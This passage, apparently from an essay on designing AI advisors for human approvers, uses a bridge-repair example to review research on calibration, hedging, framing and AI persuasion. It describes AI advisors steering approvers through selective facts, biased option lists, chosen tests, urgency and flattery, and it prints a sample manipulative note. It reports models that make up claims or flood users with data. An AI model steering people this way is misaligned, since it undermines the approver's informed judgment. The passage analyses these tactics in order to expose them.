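Only the difference between recommendations and the plain table is statistically significant. The groups were so small that the hints could be anywhere from harmless to nearly as misleading as the recommendations. The pilots' remarks show how hints can mislead. The system marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red, although the pilots considered the wetness unimportant. Several found the red hard to ignore, and one said it had made him look at Hanover. Pilots with the plain table barely mentioned the wet runway.

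The table alone gave the pilots much of what they wanted. Thirty of the 32 said the tool's greatest benefit was having so much information in one place. Zhang (2025) concludes in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* that AI should support the steps leading up to a decision instead of going straight to the answer. For the bridge, the AI could present a table of the options and note that the photographs and the sensor readings conflict about the wear. That would suit an experienced engineer with time to investigate, but a less experienced one might know that something needs checking without knowing what to do about it.

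### Whoever writes the list also steers

An advisor that offers several options still influences the approver's choice. Leaving out the partial repair changed the engineer's choice, and adding options can have a similar effect.

Suppose an AI advisor uses five defensible methods to estimate how long replacing the bearing will close the bridge, and gets 80, 90, 100, 130 and 140 days. If it adds two small variations on the method that gave the longest estimate, and these give 140 and 145 days, the middle estimate rises from 100 to 130. An engineer who settles on the middle estimate will then expect the closure to last a month longer, even though the advisor reported every figure honestly. Five participants in the path-map experiment relied on the middle analysis, although being in the middle of a list doesn't make a method better.

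The order of the options also affects which ones people consider. In another of the pilots' scenarios, an engine failure, five of the eight pilots with the plain table considered the first few airports in it, which were the closest. With the AI's recommendations at the top, all eight considered the recommended airports.

Some options are missing from an AI's list because the system can't represent them. The sepsis AI could recommend only 12 fixed plans, and none of them was to give fluid first and add a vasopressor only if the fluid failed. In one case, physicians who saw the AI's recommendation chose that kind of plan 24 percentage points more often than unaided physicians did. They could choose it because the list of options came from the researchers and not from the AI, which would have left it out.

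A list also makes it easier for approvers to fool themselves. Two participants in the path-map experiment worried about p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives the result you want. Another chose the analysis closest to what they already believed. An approver who wants to save money can usually find an option that justifies it, especially in a longer list.

### Rules for a fair list

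These experiments suggest some rules for writing the list, though nobody in them tested the rules as a set:

- Include doing nothing, or carrying on as before, with its costs and risks described as fully as those of the other options.
- Include the best option that the advisor would argue against, and describe it as a supporter would.
- Treat variations on one plan as a single option. Replacing the bearing in March and replacing it in May should not take up two rows.
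- Give the same facts about every option, in the same units, including what each would cost if it went wrong.
- Sort the options by something the approver can check, such as price, and reserve warning colours for problems that could change the decision.
- State any preference once, along with the assumption it depends on. An advisor that hides its lean can still act on it when it chooses the options.
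- Say which serious options were left out and why, and let the approver add one of her own.

Three or four options are a sensible default, since nine analyses did not clearly help more than three. If two options are nearly the same, the advisor should drop one of them before it drops the "do nothing" option.

The bridge list already includes monitoring, which is the option closest to doing nothing. Suppose the engineer knows that most heavy lorries could use another bridge, and she asks the advisor to add a weight limit as an option. The advisor estimates that the limit would cost €150,000, including the detours, and leave a 2% chance of a sudden failure within five years. The list, sorted by price, would then look like this.

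| Option | Price | Chance of a sudden failure within five years | Has the lowest expected cost if a sudden failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | €40,000 | 4% | Less than €5.5 million |
| Weight limit | €150,000 | 2% | €5.5 million to €30 million |
| Partial repair | €300,000 | 1.5% | €30 million to €60 million |
| Replace now | €900,000 | 0.5% | More than €60 million |

With the original three options, an engineer who puts the cost of a sudden failure at €20 million would have chosen partial repair, at an expected cost of €600,000. The weight limit lowers this to €550,000. The advisor's figures for the original options were correct, so she would have had no reason to object to them. She found the better option only because she knew about the other bridge and could add a row.

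## How should the AI state its uncertainty?

The table with the weight limit lists a chance of sudden failure for every option, but not how far the engineer should trust those percentages. Adding "confidence: 80%" to the report wouldn't help much, because it wouldn't show whether the advisor is unsure about a fact, a forecast, its own reliability or what the engineer values. She would need to respond differently to each.

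### Why one figure is not enough

| What is uncertain | In the bridge case | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | Is the wear 16 mm, as the sensor reads, or about 6 mm, as the photographs show? | A hand measurement |
| A forecast | Will the bearing fail within five years? | Better data, though only time will settle it |
| The advisor's reliability | How well did its earlier forecasts match what happened? | A record of past cases |
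| What the approver values | How bad would a sudden failure be? | A decision by the engineer or the council |

Suppose the advisor gives the sensor an 80% chance of being right. If the photographs are right instead, the chance of a sudden failure falls to 2% with monitoring and 0.8% after partial repair, and stays at 0.5% after replacement. Which of the original three options has the lowest expected cost then depends on both the wear and the loss from a failure.

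| Loss from a sudden failure | Cheapest if the sensor is right | Cheapest if the photographs are right | Chance that replacement is cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| €15 million | Partial repair | Monitor | 0% |
| €30 million | Partial repair | Partial repair | 0% |
| €80 million | Replace now | Partial repair | 80% |
| €250 million | Replace now | Replace now | 100% |

The evidence is the same in every row, so the advisor can't say how confident it is in "replace now" until someone has chosen a value for the loss. That value also determines which facts are worth checking. At €30 million, partial repair is cheapest whichever reading is right, so the engineer can skip the hand measurement. At €80 million, the measurement could change her decision.

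The advisor could include its doubt about the sensor in the forecast and report a 3.6% chance of failure with monitoring (0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 2%). That is the right figure to use if she must decide today, but it doesn't show that half a day's work would change the forecast to either 4% or 2%.

She could also mistake confidence in the recommendation for confidence that the bearing will fail. Even if a monitored bearing has a 4% chance of failing within five years, replacing it will probably turn out to have been unnecessary, but it can still be the right choice.

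### Calibration and the Brier score

An advisor is calibrated if the things it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it states. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that calibration is a property of many answers taken together and is separate from accuracy.

To be useful, the advisor's probabilities must be calibrated and must also discriminate, which means they are higher when the advisor is right than when it is wrong. An advisor that is right in 80% of cases and always states 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't help the approver find the 20% of cases where it is wrong.

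The Brier score rewards both. For each forecast it is

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the true chance is 0.7. An advisor that states 0.7 scores 0.09 when the thing happens and 0.49 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). An advisor that states 0.95 scores almost nothing when the thing happens but 0.90 when it doesn't, and averages about 0.27.

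If the true chance is q and the advisor states p, its average score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The advisor can't change q(1 − q), so it gets the lowest, and so best, average by stating p = q. This also makes the score useful as a training reward. The score penalises excessive caution too. An advisor that states 0.6 when the true chance is 0.9 averages 0.18, twice the 0.09 it would average by stating 0.9.

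The Brier score is less informative about rare disasters. If the true chance of failure with monitoring is 4%, an advisor that states 4% scores 0.0384 on average, and one that states 0.5% scores 0.0396. The scores are nearly the same, although the second advisor understates the danger eightfold and, at €60 million per failure, understates the expected cost by €2.1 million. The city would learn more by counting failures. If the forecasts are accurate, about eight of 200 bridges with a stated chance of 4% should fail within five years, compared with one of 200 at 0.5%.

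### How well calibrated are current models?

A language model's confidence can come from the probabilities it computes internally or from what it writes, such as "I am 80% sure". *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* notes that either can be well calibrated while the other is not, and that users see only the text.

In recent tests, models' stated confidence was mostly a poor guide to whether their answers were right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on the narrow task in its title. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether an answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. The models differed reliably in their average confidence, so a high figure was a better clue to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026),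 models labelled their confidence high, medium or low. They seldom chose low, and the labels did not predict which answers were correct.

Models seem to be overconfident partly because they favour their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presented answers to exam questions either as the model's own or as the user's. Every model tested was more confident when the answer appeared to be its own, and the extra confidence did not improve calibration. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced overconfidence considerably without any further training. An advisor's developer could do the same by having the model rate its confidence in a recommendation as if the approver had written it.

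Training can also reduce overconfidence. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a small model stated more than 50% confidence in 92% of its wrong answers on one set of questions before training, and in 4% of its wrong answers afterward. Its accuracy stayed at about 36%. Part of that improvement would be easy to get, because a model that is usually wrong can become better calibrated just by lowering its confidence in every answer.

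None of these tests involved forecasts about bridges, where an advisor might do better or worse. Before engineers rely on the advisor's stated chances, the city should compare them with its own records.

### How people read doubt

Even a well-calibrated advisor has to express its doubt in a form that people interpret correctly. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's". Many writers would treat "I'm pretty sure it's" and "I'm pretty certain it's" as the same claim, but reliance was 52% for the first and 80% for the second.

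Microsoft suggests that designers use phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…" to reduce overreliance, and warns that such measures can backfire. Its guidance draws on a 2024 experiment in which 404 people answered yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from an AI that was right half the time. For some of those with help, the AI hedged half of its answers, either in the first person or impersonally ("It's unclear, but…").

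| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | – | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference. They also made people less willing to use the system.

The hedges were unrelated to whether the AI was right, so they could not show people which answers to doubt. They made people more careful, which helped because the AI was wrong so often. A first-person hedge raised accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. If these exploratory estimates held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, hedging answers at random would reduce accuracy by about 2 percentage points (0.1 × 8.4 − 0.9 × 3.0).

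Numbers are less vague than "pretty sure", but people still have to work out what the number measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of AI chatbots. Some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or as how closely the answer matched its source. One person thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

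Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some also saw a confidence indicator, which was either high or low (85% or 30% in the percentage version). On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The indicator's format made no clear difference to these ratings. Percentages led to slightly less trust than plain "high" or "low" labels, although most people in the earlier interviews had preferred percentages.

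A gap of 0.15 points is small for a signal that could mean the difference between 85% and 30%. The participants rated a screenshot and had no decision to make, so the indicators might matter more to someone who would suffer from an error. When people learned that an answer was wrong, they lost more trust if the chatbot had been confident. An advisor that overstates its confidence may therefore lose an approver's trust in its good advice too.

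Readers also infer confidence from prose that never mentions it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read models' explanations of their answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all old by now. Between a right answer and a wrong one, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the right one about 75% of the time, but people's estimates were higher for it only about 59% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

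The researchers then simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the responses where the two agreed. People estimated more accurately how likely the model was to be right, but their final answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They knew which answers to doubt but didn't know enough to find better ones. When they changed the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. A bridge engineer who can order a measurement is better able to resolve a doubt, if the advisor tells her which fact is uncertain.

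### Accuracy on similar cases

An advisor can also show how reliable it is by reporting its past accuracy. In *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), 272 people judged whether 40 individuals earned more than $80,000 a year. Most had help from an AI that was right about 80% of the time. One group saw how accurate the AI had been on similar individuals. The researchers calculated this by sorting past cases into sets where the AI tended to succeed or fail. After each judgment, everyone learned whether it was correct.

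| What participants saw | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |
| Prediction and its confidence in this case | 82.5% |

Only the groups given information about the particular case did significantly better than people without AI. Showing people the AI's overall accuracy made them more likely to follow it but did not clearly improve their judgments. This makes sense because a figure like "right 80% of the time" is the same for every case, so it doesn't help people tell when the AI is wrong. The comparison with people without AI is less reliable because the researchers recruited that group separately rather than assigning people to it at random.

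*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) uses the same study to recommend that medical AI report its performance on similar cases, and describes this information as especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The study's results don't support that claim. Behzad and colleagues had chosen the AI's eight errors so that its confidence and its accuracy on similar cases were both misleadingly high for four and appropriately low for the other four. On the first four, the odds that people followed the AI were about 1.9 times as high when they saw its similar-case accuracy as when they saw only its prediction, and 2.8 times as high when they saw a confidence score. On the other four, the odds were about 45% lower with similar-case accuracy and 39% lower with a confidence score. A low value on either measure helped people reject the AI's errors, but a high value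 misled them, and the differences between the two measures could be due to chance.

Similar cases are easier for an approver to check than a confidence score from the advisor, because the city can keep its own record of past forecasts and outcomes. But the city has to decide what counts as similar, and there are often few close matches. If the advisor was right about nine of ten comparable bridges, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The report should therefore give the count as well as the percentage.

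### An advisor that sometimes gives no advice

An advisor that is too unsure to be useful could decline to recommend anything, which is called abstention. People who see an AI's answer rarely say "I don't know", so an advisor that sometimes withholds its answer might seem to restore some of their independent judgment.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people respond to an AI advisor that sometimes gives no advice. The 455 participants made eight personal-finance decisions, each time choosing an option before they saw any advice. The AI advised one group every time, but showed the other group "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions, picked at random. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

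| How participants rated their own expertise | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall among everyone else could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of participant is statistically significant. Responses depended on how expert participants believed they were, but not clearly on how accurate they were before receiving advice.

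Abstention seems to have done more to keep self-rated experts from becoming less receptive to the AI's advice than to make them more receptive. Among those whose first choice was poor, acceptance fell from 56.7% to 41.4% over the session when the AI always advised, but rose from 60.6% to 67.2% when it sometimes abstained. Self-rated experts also found the abstaining AI less tiring, but the researchers estimated that this accounted for only about 2 percentage points of the increase in acceptance.

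None of this shows that they judged more independently. Each decision had two equally good options. In the last two decisions, if a participant had already chosen one of them, the AI recommended the other, so anyone who switched was following the AI without gaining anything. The increase in acceptance appeared larger among self-rated experts who had started with a poor option, which is a good sign for accuracy, but the subgroups were too small to be sure.

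The advice was also never wrong, so the experiment can't show whether people would have rejected bad advice. Suppose an advisor is wrong one time in ten and self-rated experts accept right and wrong advice equally often. If their acceptance rate rose from 38.2% to 53.3%, then out of every 100 recommendations they would accept about 48 right ones instead of 34, and about 5 wrong ones instead of 4. Their accuracy would probably improve, but they would be no better at telling right advice from wrong.

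In the experiment, participants were told that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, but its silences were random. If an advisor instead abstained when it was unsure, its advice could improve because it would withhold its weakest recommendations. Approvers could also learn to assume that anything it does recommend is sound.

A complete refusal would also deprive the bridge engineer of forecasts she needs. The advisor could instead report each option's chance of failure and decline to recommend one until she or the council has chosen a value for the loss a failure would cause.

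### Ignored warnings and earned trust

A warning on every answer is no more useful than an objection in every report. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes", which is true but applies equally to everything ChatGPT writes. People may also suspect that the AI hedges to avoid liability. A few participants thought so in the medical experiment behind Microsoft's guidance, though most thought it hedged because it couldn't answer the question. An engineer who thinks hedges protect the advisor's developer has good reason to skip them.

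The experiments above were too short to show whether people learn to ignore constant hedging. But Wolczynski and colleagues cite research in which large numbers of hospital software alerts made clinicians less likely to act on them, and the same could easily happen with hedges. An advisor can reduce this risk by stating doubt only where it is greater than usual or could change the decision.

Good calibration creates a different problem, because an approver who learns that the advisor's confidence is reliable will stop checking its confident answers. That is usually reasonable on questions of fact. But if a perfectly calibrated advisor gives 1,000 answers at 95% confidence, about 50 of them are wrong, and an approver who checks only the low-confidence answers will find none of those errors. The misleading cases in the study by Behzad and colleagues show the same danger on a small scale.

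The advisor should state its confidence precisely, because approvers need that information to find the less certain answers. Random checks of confident answers would catch some of the 50 errors. The city should also limit confidence figures to predictions and leave them off value judgments. A good record of predicting wear and failures is not evidence about how much the city should pay to avoid a closure, but a label such as "95% confident: replace now" could lead the engineer to trust the advisor on both.

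### What a useful statement contains

A useful statement says what each probability refers to, what it rests on, and what could change it. For the worn bearing, using the original three options, the advisor could write:

> There is about an 80% chance that the sensor's reading of 16 mm is right and a 20% chance that the wear is closer to the 6 mm in the photographs. A hand measurement would settle this in half a day. If the sensor is right, the chance of a sudden failure within five years is 4% with monitoring, 1.5% after partial repair and 0.5% after replacement. If the photographs are right, the chances are 2%, 0.8% and 0.5%. Of 40 earlier bridges given a chance of about 4%, two failed within five years. This sample is too small to rule out a true rate of 1% or 15%. This report does not estimate how bad a failure would be for the city. If you put the loss between €22 million and €60 million,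 partial repair has the lowest expected cost whichever reading is right, so you don't need the measurement.

Engineers tend to be comfortable with percentages, but other approvers may prefer counts, such as "about 4 in 100 bridges like this one". Words like "likely" can accompany the numbers but shouldn't replace them, because people respond differently even to phrases as similar as "pretty sure" and "pretty certain".

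The advisor should leave out doubts that couldn't affect the choice. The engineer doesn't need to know that the contractors' quotes might be off by €5,000, because that wouldn't change which option is best for her. The report should include the uncertainty about past forecasts. Suppose the true rate with monitoring were 1% instead of 4%, and the rate after partial repair were proportionally lower. For an engineer who puts the loss at €30 million, monitoring would then have an expected cost of €340,000, compared with about €410,000 for partial repair, so her best choice would change.

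## When does true advice still steer the approver?

A recommendation can give every figure correctly and still push the approver toward one option. Suppose the city's advisor sends the engineer this note about the worn bearing:

> An engineer of your experience will see at once that this bearing needs replacing. The sensor shows 16 mm of wear. A sudden failure is **eight times** as likely with monitoring alone as after replacement. Eleven cities in the region replaced bearings like this one last year. The contractor's quote expires on Friday. The replacement order is ready and needs only your signature.

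She could check each fact and find it true. The sensor does show 16 mm, and a 4% chance of failure is eight times 0.5%. But the note leaves out the prices, the partial repair, and the photographs that show about 6 mm of wear.

### Informing, arguing and steering

An advisor informs the approver when it gives her facts relevant to her decision, whichever option they favour. It argues openly when it says which option it leans toward and gives reasons she can examine. It steers her when it influences her choice in a way she would object to if she noticed it.

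We can tell these apart by imagining the advisor explaining each choice it made in writing the note. The engineer wouldn't mind reading that the options are in order of price, but she would mind reading that the photographs are missing because they weaken the case for replacement. Steering in this sense doesn't require intent. A language model that learned to write partly from sales copy might produce such a note without any aim, and the note would still mislead her.

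The note uses eight common means of steering.

| Means | In the note | What it does or hides |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The verdict comes before any evidence | She reads the wear figure as support for a conclusion she already has |
| Default | The replacement order is ready to sign | Any other choice means new paperwork |
| Loss wording | The note mentions only failures | With monitoring, 96 bridges in 100 would have no sudden failure |
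| Emphasis | "Eight times" is in bold | The difference is 3.5 percentage points |
| Selective facts | The sensor reading appears alone | The photographs, the prices and the partial repair |
| Urgency | The quote expires on Friday | The contractor would renew it at the same price |
| Flattery | "An engineer of your experience" | To disagree, she has to seem less experienced |
| Consensus | Eleven cities replaced theirs | Another 29 cities monitored theirs |

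Urgency and consensus can also be good evidence. If the bearing might fail this week, the engineer needs to know, and she could learn something about bearings like hers from what 40 cities decided. The note misleads her because it mentions the deadline but leaves out the renewal, and mentions 11 of the cities but leaves out the other 29.

Even labeling an option the "current arrangement" can make it act as a default. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), 117 of 137 people kept a 50-50 allocation when it was the status quo. People preferred the 50-50 split anyway, but their choices were more evenly divided when a 60-40 allocation was the status quo.

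### The same outcomes in different words

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes to fight it. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Both would save 200 people on average, but 72% chose the certain option.

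A second group read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under one programme, 400 people would die for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option. The outcomes were the same as before, so whoever chose the wording could have determined which programme most people favoured.

Language models have a similar weakness, which matters because an advisor can pick up a slant from the documents it reads. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 240 high-stakes decisions in medicine, finance, careers and law, stating each probability either as a chance of success or as the matching chance of failure. The models' recommendation changed in 32.4% of cases, but it almost never flipped between yes and no (0.6%). In the most common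 change, a model that was uncertain when given the chance of success advised against the action when given the chance of failure.

In a follow-up with three models, giving both probabilities cut the share of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 6.7%, about as often as a model changed its answer when it read the same words twice. Instructing the models to look past the wording reduced the share only to 22.8%. The experiment tested only models, so it doesn't show that giving both figures protects a human reader to the same extent.

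More information doesn't reliably help models either. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, found that six older models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the wording described losses instead of gains. When the models could first read four cards of detail about the options, the gap fell from 62 points to 4 for GPT-4.1 but rose from 60 to 66 for GPT-4o-mini. Most of the details favoured the safe option, so GPT-4.1's smaller gap may not mean that it ignored the wording.

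Wording may matter most when people first consider a question, as an approver does when she learns about a problem from the advisor's report. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), favourable wording raised people's initial support on two topics, weight-loss drugs and penalty shoot-outs, but had no significant effect on how much they later changed their minds.

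### What AI-written summaries leave out

A summary has to leave things out, so it can change a reader's decision without containing a false sentence. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had older and mostly small models summarise product reviews and news interviews. About 22% of the summaries had a different tone from the original, for example neutral where a review was positive. About 6% drew noticeably more on the beginning of the text than on its middle. If an inspection report opens with the sensor reading and has the photographs on page nine, such a summary could leave out the photographs.

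Researchers at the University of California San Diego also tested whether such changes affect decisions, in an experiment with 70 participants. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* reports that people said they would buy a product 84% of the time after reading an AI summary of a review, and 52% of the time after reading the original. MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased* notes that the researchers had looked for extreme changes, such as a negative review that became positive, so a typical summary would probably have a much smaller effect.

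The slant can also be worst where the reader most needs accuracy. According to *Soft Deception by Design*, AI summaries of hotel reviews were more positive than the reviews themselves, and the gap was largest for hotels with low ratings and hotels with few reviews.

Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, tried to vary only the values expressed in a chatbot's wording. They had 336 Americans discuss defence spending with one of three chatbots that used the same budget facts. On an 8-point scale, support for spending rose by 0.18 among people who talked to the chatbot that favoured an increase, fell by 0.25 among those who talked to the neutral one, and fell by 0.44 among those who talked to the one that favoured a cut. Only the pro-increase chatbot's effect differed significantly from the neutral one's. Both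 slanted chatbots also had instructions to persuade, so the effect came from argument as well as wording.

The researchers suggest that a message can backfire when it conflicts with a person's values, but their evidence is weak. Twelve of 35 conservatives wanted more spending after talking to the chatbot that favoured a cut, compared with 9 of 35 after talking to the neutral chatbot.

### A prosecutor who never lies

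An advisor can also steer the approver by choosing what to investigate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much influence this can give the advisor, even when it reports everything it finds and the approver reasons perfectly.

"Bayesian Persuasion" describes a judge who thinks a defendant has a 0.3 probability of being guilty and will convict if that probability reaches 0.5. A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses which test to run, but he has to report its full result, and the judge knows exactly how reliable it is. He picks a test that always flags a guilty defendant and flags an innocent one with probability 3/7.

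Out of 100 defendants, the test flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When the judge sees a flag, she correctly works out that the probability of guilt is 30/60, or 0.5, which is just enough to convict.

| Investigation | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| One that is never wrong | 30 | 0 | 100 |
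| The prosecutor's choice | 60 | 30 | 70 |

With the prosecutor's test, the judge is right no more often than if she acquitted everyone without hearing evidence. She has true information and uses it correctly, but only the prosecutor benefits.

There is a limit to what he can achieve. If the test flagged 31 innocent people instead of 30, a flag would mean a 49% chance of guilt (30/61), and the judge would acquit. More generally, the judge's beliefs after the test must average out to the belief she started with. If she starts at p and convicts at a higher threshold t, then

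share convicted × t ≤ p, so share convicted ≤ p / t

Here that gives 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%. If the prosecutor knew the judge would convict only when the probability of guilt was at least 0.9, he could get at most 33% of defendants convicted, and about 97 of her 100 verdicts would be correct. An approver known to insist on strong evidence is therefore harder to steer, but she will also reject some good recommendations when only weak evidence exists.

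The same thing could happen with bridges. Suppose the engineer thinks 30% of a certain type of bearing are badly worn, and she replaces any bearing that is at least 50% likely to be badly worn. An advisor that leans toward replacement could order a vibration test that flags every badly worn bearing and 3/7 of the sound ones, instead of a hand measurement that would show which ones are badly worn. Each flagged bearing would then be 50% likely to be badly worn, so she would replace 60% of the bearings, half of them needlessly, even though every report she read was accurate.

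An advisor can steer the approver even if every sentence it writes is accurate, because it also chooses what to investigate. Stating the test's error rate would not have been enough for the judge, who already knew it and needed a better test. An advisor should therefore list the useful checks it didn't make and what they would cost, so that the approver can request them.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume a prosecutor who cares only about convictions. An advisor that mostly shares the engineer's aims would have less reason to choose a poor test. But a real engineer may not know how often the vibration test flags sound bearings, which would make her easier to mislead than the judge.

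### How persuasive AI has become

The largest studies of AI persuasion concern political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims.

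| Change to the AI | Effect on agreement | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Asking it to use facts and evidence, instead of only asking it to persuade | +2.3 points | For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate, against 78% with other instructions |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | +2.3 points | 2.2 points fewer accurate claims |
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | 12.5 points fewer accurate claims |
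| Training with ten times the computing power | +1.6 points | Larger models were more accurate if their later training was the same |
| Tailoring the message to the person | +0.4 points | – |

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. The changes that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it state more factual claims, and more of those claims were wrong. The errors don't seem to have helped. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but didn't persuade people any better.

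*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 text conversations. AI moved agreement by about 13 points, while professional canvassers moved it by 6.9 points and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. Among people who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

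The AI lost its lead when the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as the debaters' own. Under that limit, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. Whether they thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

Earlier work gave personal information a larger role in persuasion. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, ran debates with 900 participants. When GPT-4 had personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64.4% of the pairs that weren't tied, which corresponds to 81% higher odds (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). In an earlier version, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4's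 advantage without personal details was not statistically significant (p = 0.31).

That doesn't show that the details made the difference, because a significant result and an insignificant one can be close together. In the much larger 2025 experiments, tailoring added less than half a point on average, though other kinds of tailoring might work better.

### From political opinions to professional approval

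The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to approvers. The models were trying to persuade, and the participants were paid volunteers with no responsibility for the outcome and often little reason to hold firm views. Moving 13 points on an agreement scale is also different from signing a €900,000 order. An engineer knows more about bearings than most people do, and she can order a measurement.

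However, knowledge may offer only modest protection. In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. A written report should persuade less than a conversation. In the 2025 experiments, talking with GPT-4o shifted people's opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. But many advisors answer questions about their reports, which puts the approver in a conversation.

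Persuasion fades over time, which helps voters more than approvers. In a follow-up 5 to 10 months after the 2026 conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An engineer who signs off on a report the day she reads it decides before the effect can fade.

Evidence from professionals also suggests that true advice can steer the people who receive it. The analysts in the Greenfields trial heard only honest advocacy and still usually followed it. *Validating LLM Output?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that when the management consultants in the study challenged a language model's answers, it sometimes flooded them with data and analyses they hadn't asked for. Stephen Downes, who writes about online education, objects that the study used OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023 and that its business case may not have had a correct answer. If there was none, the model may have been defending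 a reasonable view. The study is therefore weak evidence that models defend errors, but the consultants still received more material than they could check.

The effect of volume is the finding most likely to apply to approvers, because they also have limited time to check claims. A report with 37 true facts in favour of replacement could persuade an engineer who has time to check three. That is another reason to include only facts that could change her decision.

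### The bridge note in plain words

A plain version of the note could read:

> The three options for the worn bearing are given in order of price, with the number of sudden failures expected within five years among 1,000 bridges like this one. Monitoring costs €40,000, and 40 bridges would fail and 960 would not. Partial repair costs €300,000, and 15 would fail and 985 would not. Replacing the bearing now costs €900,000, and 5 would fail and 995 would not. These forecasts use the sensor's reading of 16 mm of wear, but photographs from May show about 6 mm. A hand measurement would take half a day. The advisor leans toward replacement because it assumed that a sudden failure would cost the city €80 million. Partial repair or monitoring would be cheaper overall if a failure would cost less than €60 million, or if the measurement comes out near 6 mm and a failure would cost €80 million or less.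 You or the council should set that figure. The contractor's quote expires on Friday but will be renewed at the same price. The attached form has no option selected.

The advisor now presents the options, sorted by price, and the evidence before saying which option it leans toward. The form is blank, so choosing partial repair takes no more effort than choosing replacement.

The counts include both failures and non-failures. The bold "eight times" is unnecessary because 40 and 5 show both the ratio and how rare failures are. The partial repair, the prices and the photographs are back because each could change her decision.

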